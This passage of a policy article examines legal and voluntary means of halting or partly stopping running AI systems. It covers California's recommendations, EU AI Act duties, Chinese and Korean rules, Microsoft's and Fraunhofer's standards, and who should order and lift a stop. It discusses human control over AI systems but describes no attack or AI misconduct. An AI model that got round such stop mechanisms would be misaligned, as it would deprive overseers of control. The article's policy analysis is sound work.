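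One of California's other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. An official who learns of a fault after 15 days may be too late to order a useful stop. Another recommendation is that the state consider assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire their own. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". An auditor who depends on a company for future work may be too willing to approve a restart.

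### Rules in Europe and Asia

The EU AI Act gives the people who run a system more responsibility. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary purchasing. These duties were originally due to apply to most such uses from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

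The manufacturer might also use one AI system to schedule job interviews and rank applicants. If the rankings are biased, Article 26 requires the company to suspend use of "that system". It is unclear whether turning off the rankings alone would be enough. The company could avoid the problem by buying separate systems for scheduling and ranking. Perez criticizes the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume.

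Chinese rules provide for limiting an AI service's functions as well as stopping the service. Under interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must respond to illegal use by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. A duty introduced in 2026 also includes both steps. However, the 2023 measures address misconduct by users, and a company could comply fully without being able to stop a biased function. South Korea's law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at an agency's request.

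Perez found binding rules of any kind in only seven of the forty instruments he examined. No U.S. law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards come closer to a partial off-switch. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for example, includes instructions on turning features off. Perez found no similar design commitment in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which provides for halting a model already running.

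The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is more thorough in its assessment catalogue. It asks companies to identify situations where they would have to shut down an AI application completely or partly, including cases of discrimination that they can't fix immediately. For each situation, the company records the reason for the shutdown, its priority, who carries it out and how, and how the company will make up for the lost service. The company also compares the losses from stopping with the damage the application could do if it kept running.

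The catalogue calls for similar plans for individual subfunctions and documentation of the technical means to shut them down. Companies that follow it also have to check which other systems and business processes rely on a subfunction and prepare for its loss. At the manufacturer, this check would show that the production planners rely on the delivery dates that the negotiating function arranges with suppliers. The catalogue contains most of what a partial off-switch needs, but companies don't have to follow it.

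| Provision | Status in early December 2026 | Narrowest stop it names | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before the House | One account, user or use pattern; disabling one capability is only for consideration | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate fast-track attempt failed | Shutdown of an AI system | The company |
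| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Full shutdown | The developer |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | Shutdown of a model | The company, or the state if the company refuses |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties phased in | Interrupting or suspending a high-risk system | The people overseeing it and the deployer |
| Microsoft's standard | Internal company policy | One feature | Microsoft |
| Fraunhofer's catalogue | Voluntary | One subfunction | People the company names |

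None of these provisions ties a stop to how much discretion a function involves. The kill function in European trading rules doesn't either.

Lawmakers have a good reason to use criteria other than discretion. They are mainly worried about disasters, and a system that can break into a power grid is dangerous even if it follows precise instructions. A legal rule based on discretion would also give companies a reason to describe their most profitable functions as routine. To check those descriptions, regulators would need evidence, such as how often independent reviewers reached the same answer on a sample of cases.

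### Operators or a public authority

Operators usually know best how to make a stop narrow. Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive intervention, which may require officials to know where an incident comes from, who controls the intervention, and how to verify that it worked. An official is unlikely to know that the manufacturer pays matched and disputed invoices under separate permissions, and so might stop both. The Fable 5 order illustrates this risk, since it ended up cutting off every user.

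An operator may stop too few functions when other people bear most of the harm, or may not stop any. In many of the incidents Perez studied, nobody had the power to compel a stop. A public authority could hold that power.

It could also notice faults that no single operator can see. Suppose 100 companies use the same model to choose suppliers, and each normally gives the same supplier about 10 orders a week. If each company's orders rise to 13, no company is likely to notice, because a change that small often happens by chance. Across all 100 companies, the supplier gets 300 extra orders a week, far more than chance would explain if the companies' orders vary independently. The model's provider might also see this pattern, but it could lose customers by reporting it.

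Giving governments the power to order partial stops is also risky, because if operators act sooner when a stop is less disruptive, governments may too. Shutting down a popular chatbot would bring immediate protests, but ordering it to stop answering questions about one political subject might attract little attention. Officials should therefore have to publish their reasons, at least after the emergency, and a court should be able to review even a narrow order quickly. Anthropic took a similar position in June, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

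It is probably best for the authority to specify the result and a deadline, and for the operator to choose the means. For example, an authority could give the manufacturer until six o'clock to stop its system from making new commitments to suppliers and to prove that it had done so. The manufacturer could revoke three permissions and keep paying invoices. If it missed the deadline or failed the check, the authority could order a full stop. California's recommendations follow part of this approach, since the state would step in only after a company refused.

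This arrangement works only if the authority can check the operator's claims. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. Perez also proposes requiring operators to keep the stop working at each point where someone can halt an agent, and creating a public emergency power over infrastructure. That power would be too coarse for a partial stop, so it would be most useful against a system whose operator had lost control or couldn't be found.

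Whoever orders a stop should have a say in ending it. The manufacturer could end a stop ordered by its own clerk once the function had passed its tests and two people had signed. If a public authority had ordered the stop, the manufacturer would submit the same test results and the authority would have to respond by a fixed date. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary doesn't answer. Granting unanswered requests would also be risky, since an overworked agency could let a faulty function restart by missing a deadline. A safer rule would send an unanswered request to an independent reviewer and keep the function off until the reviewer decided.
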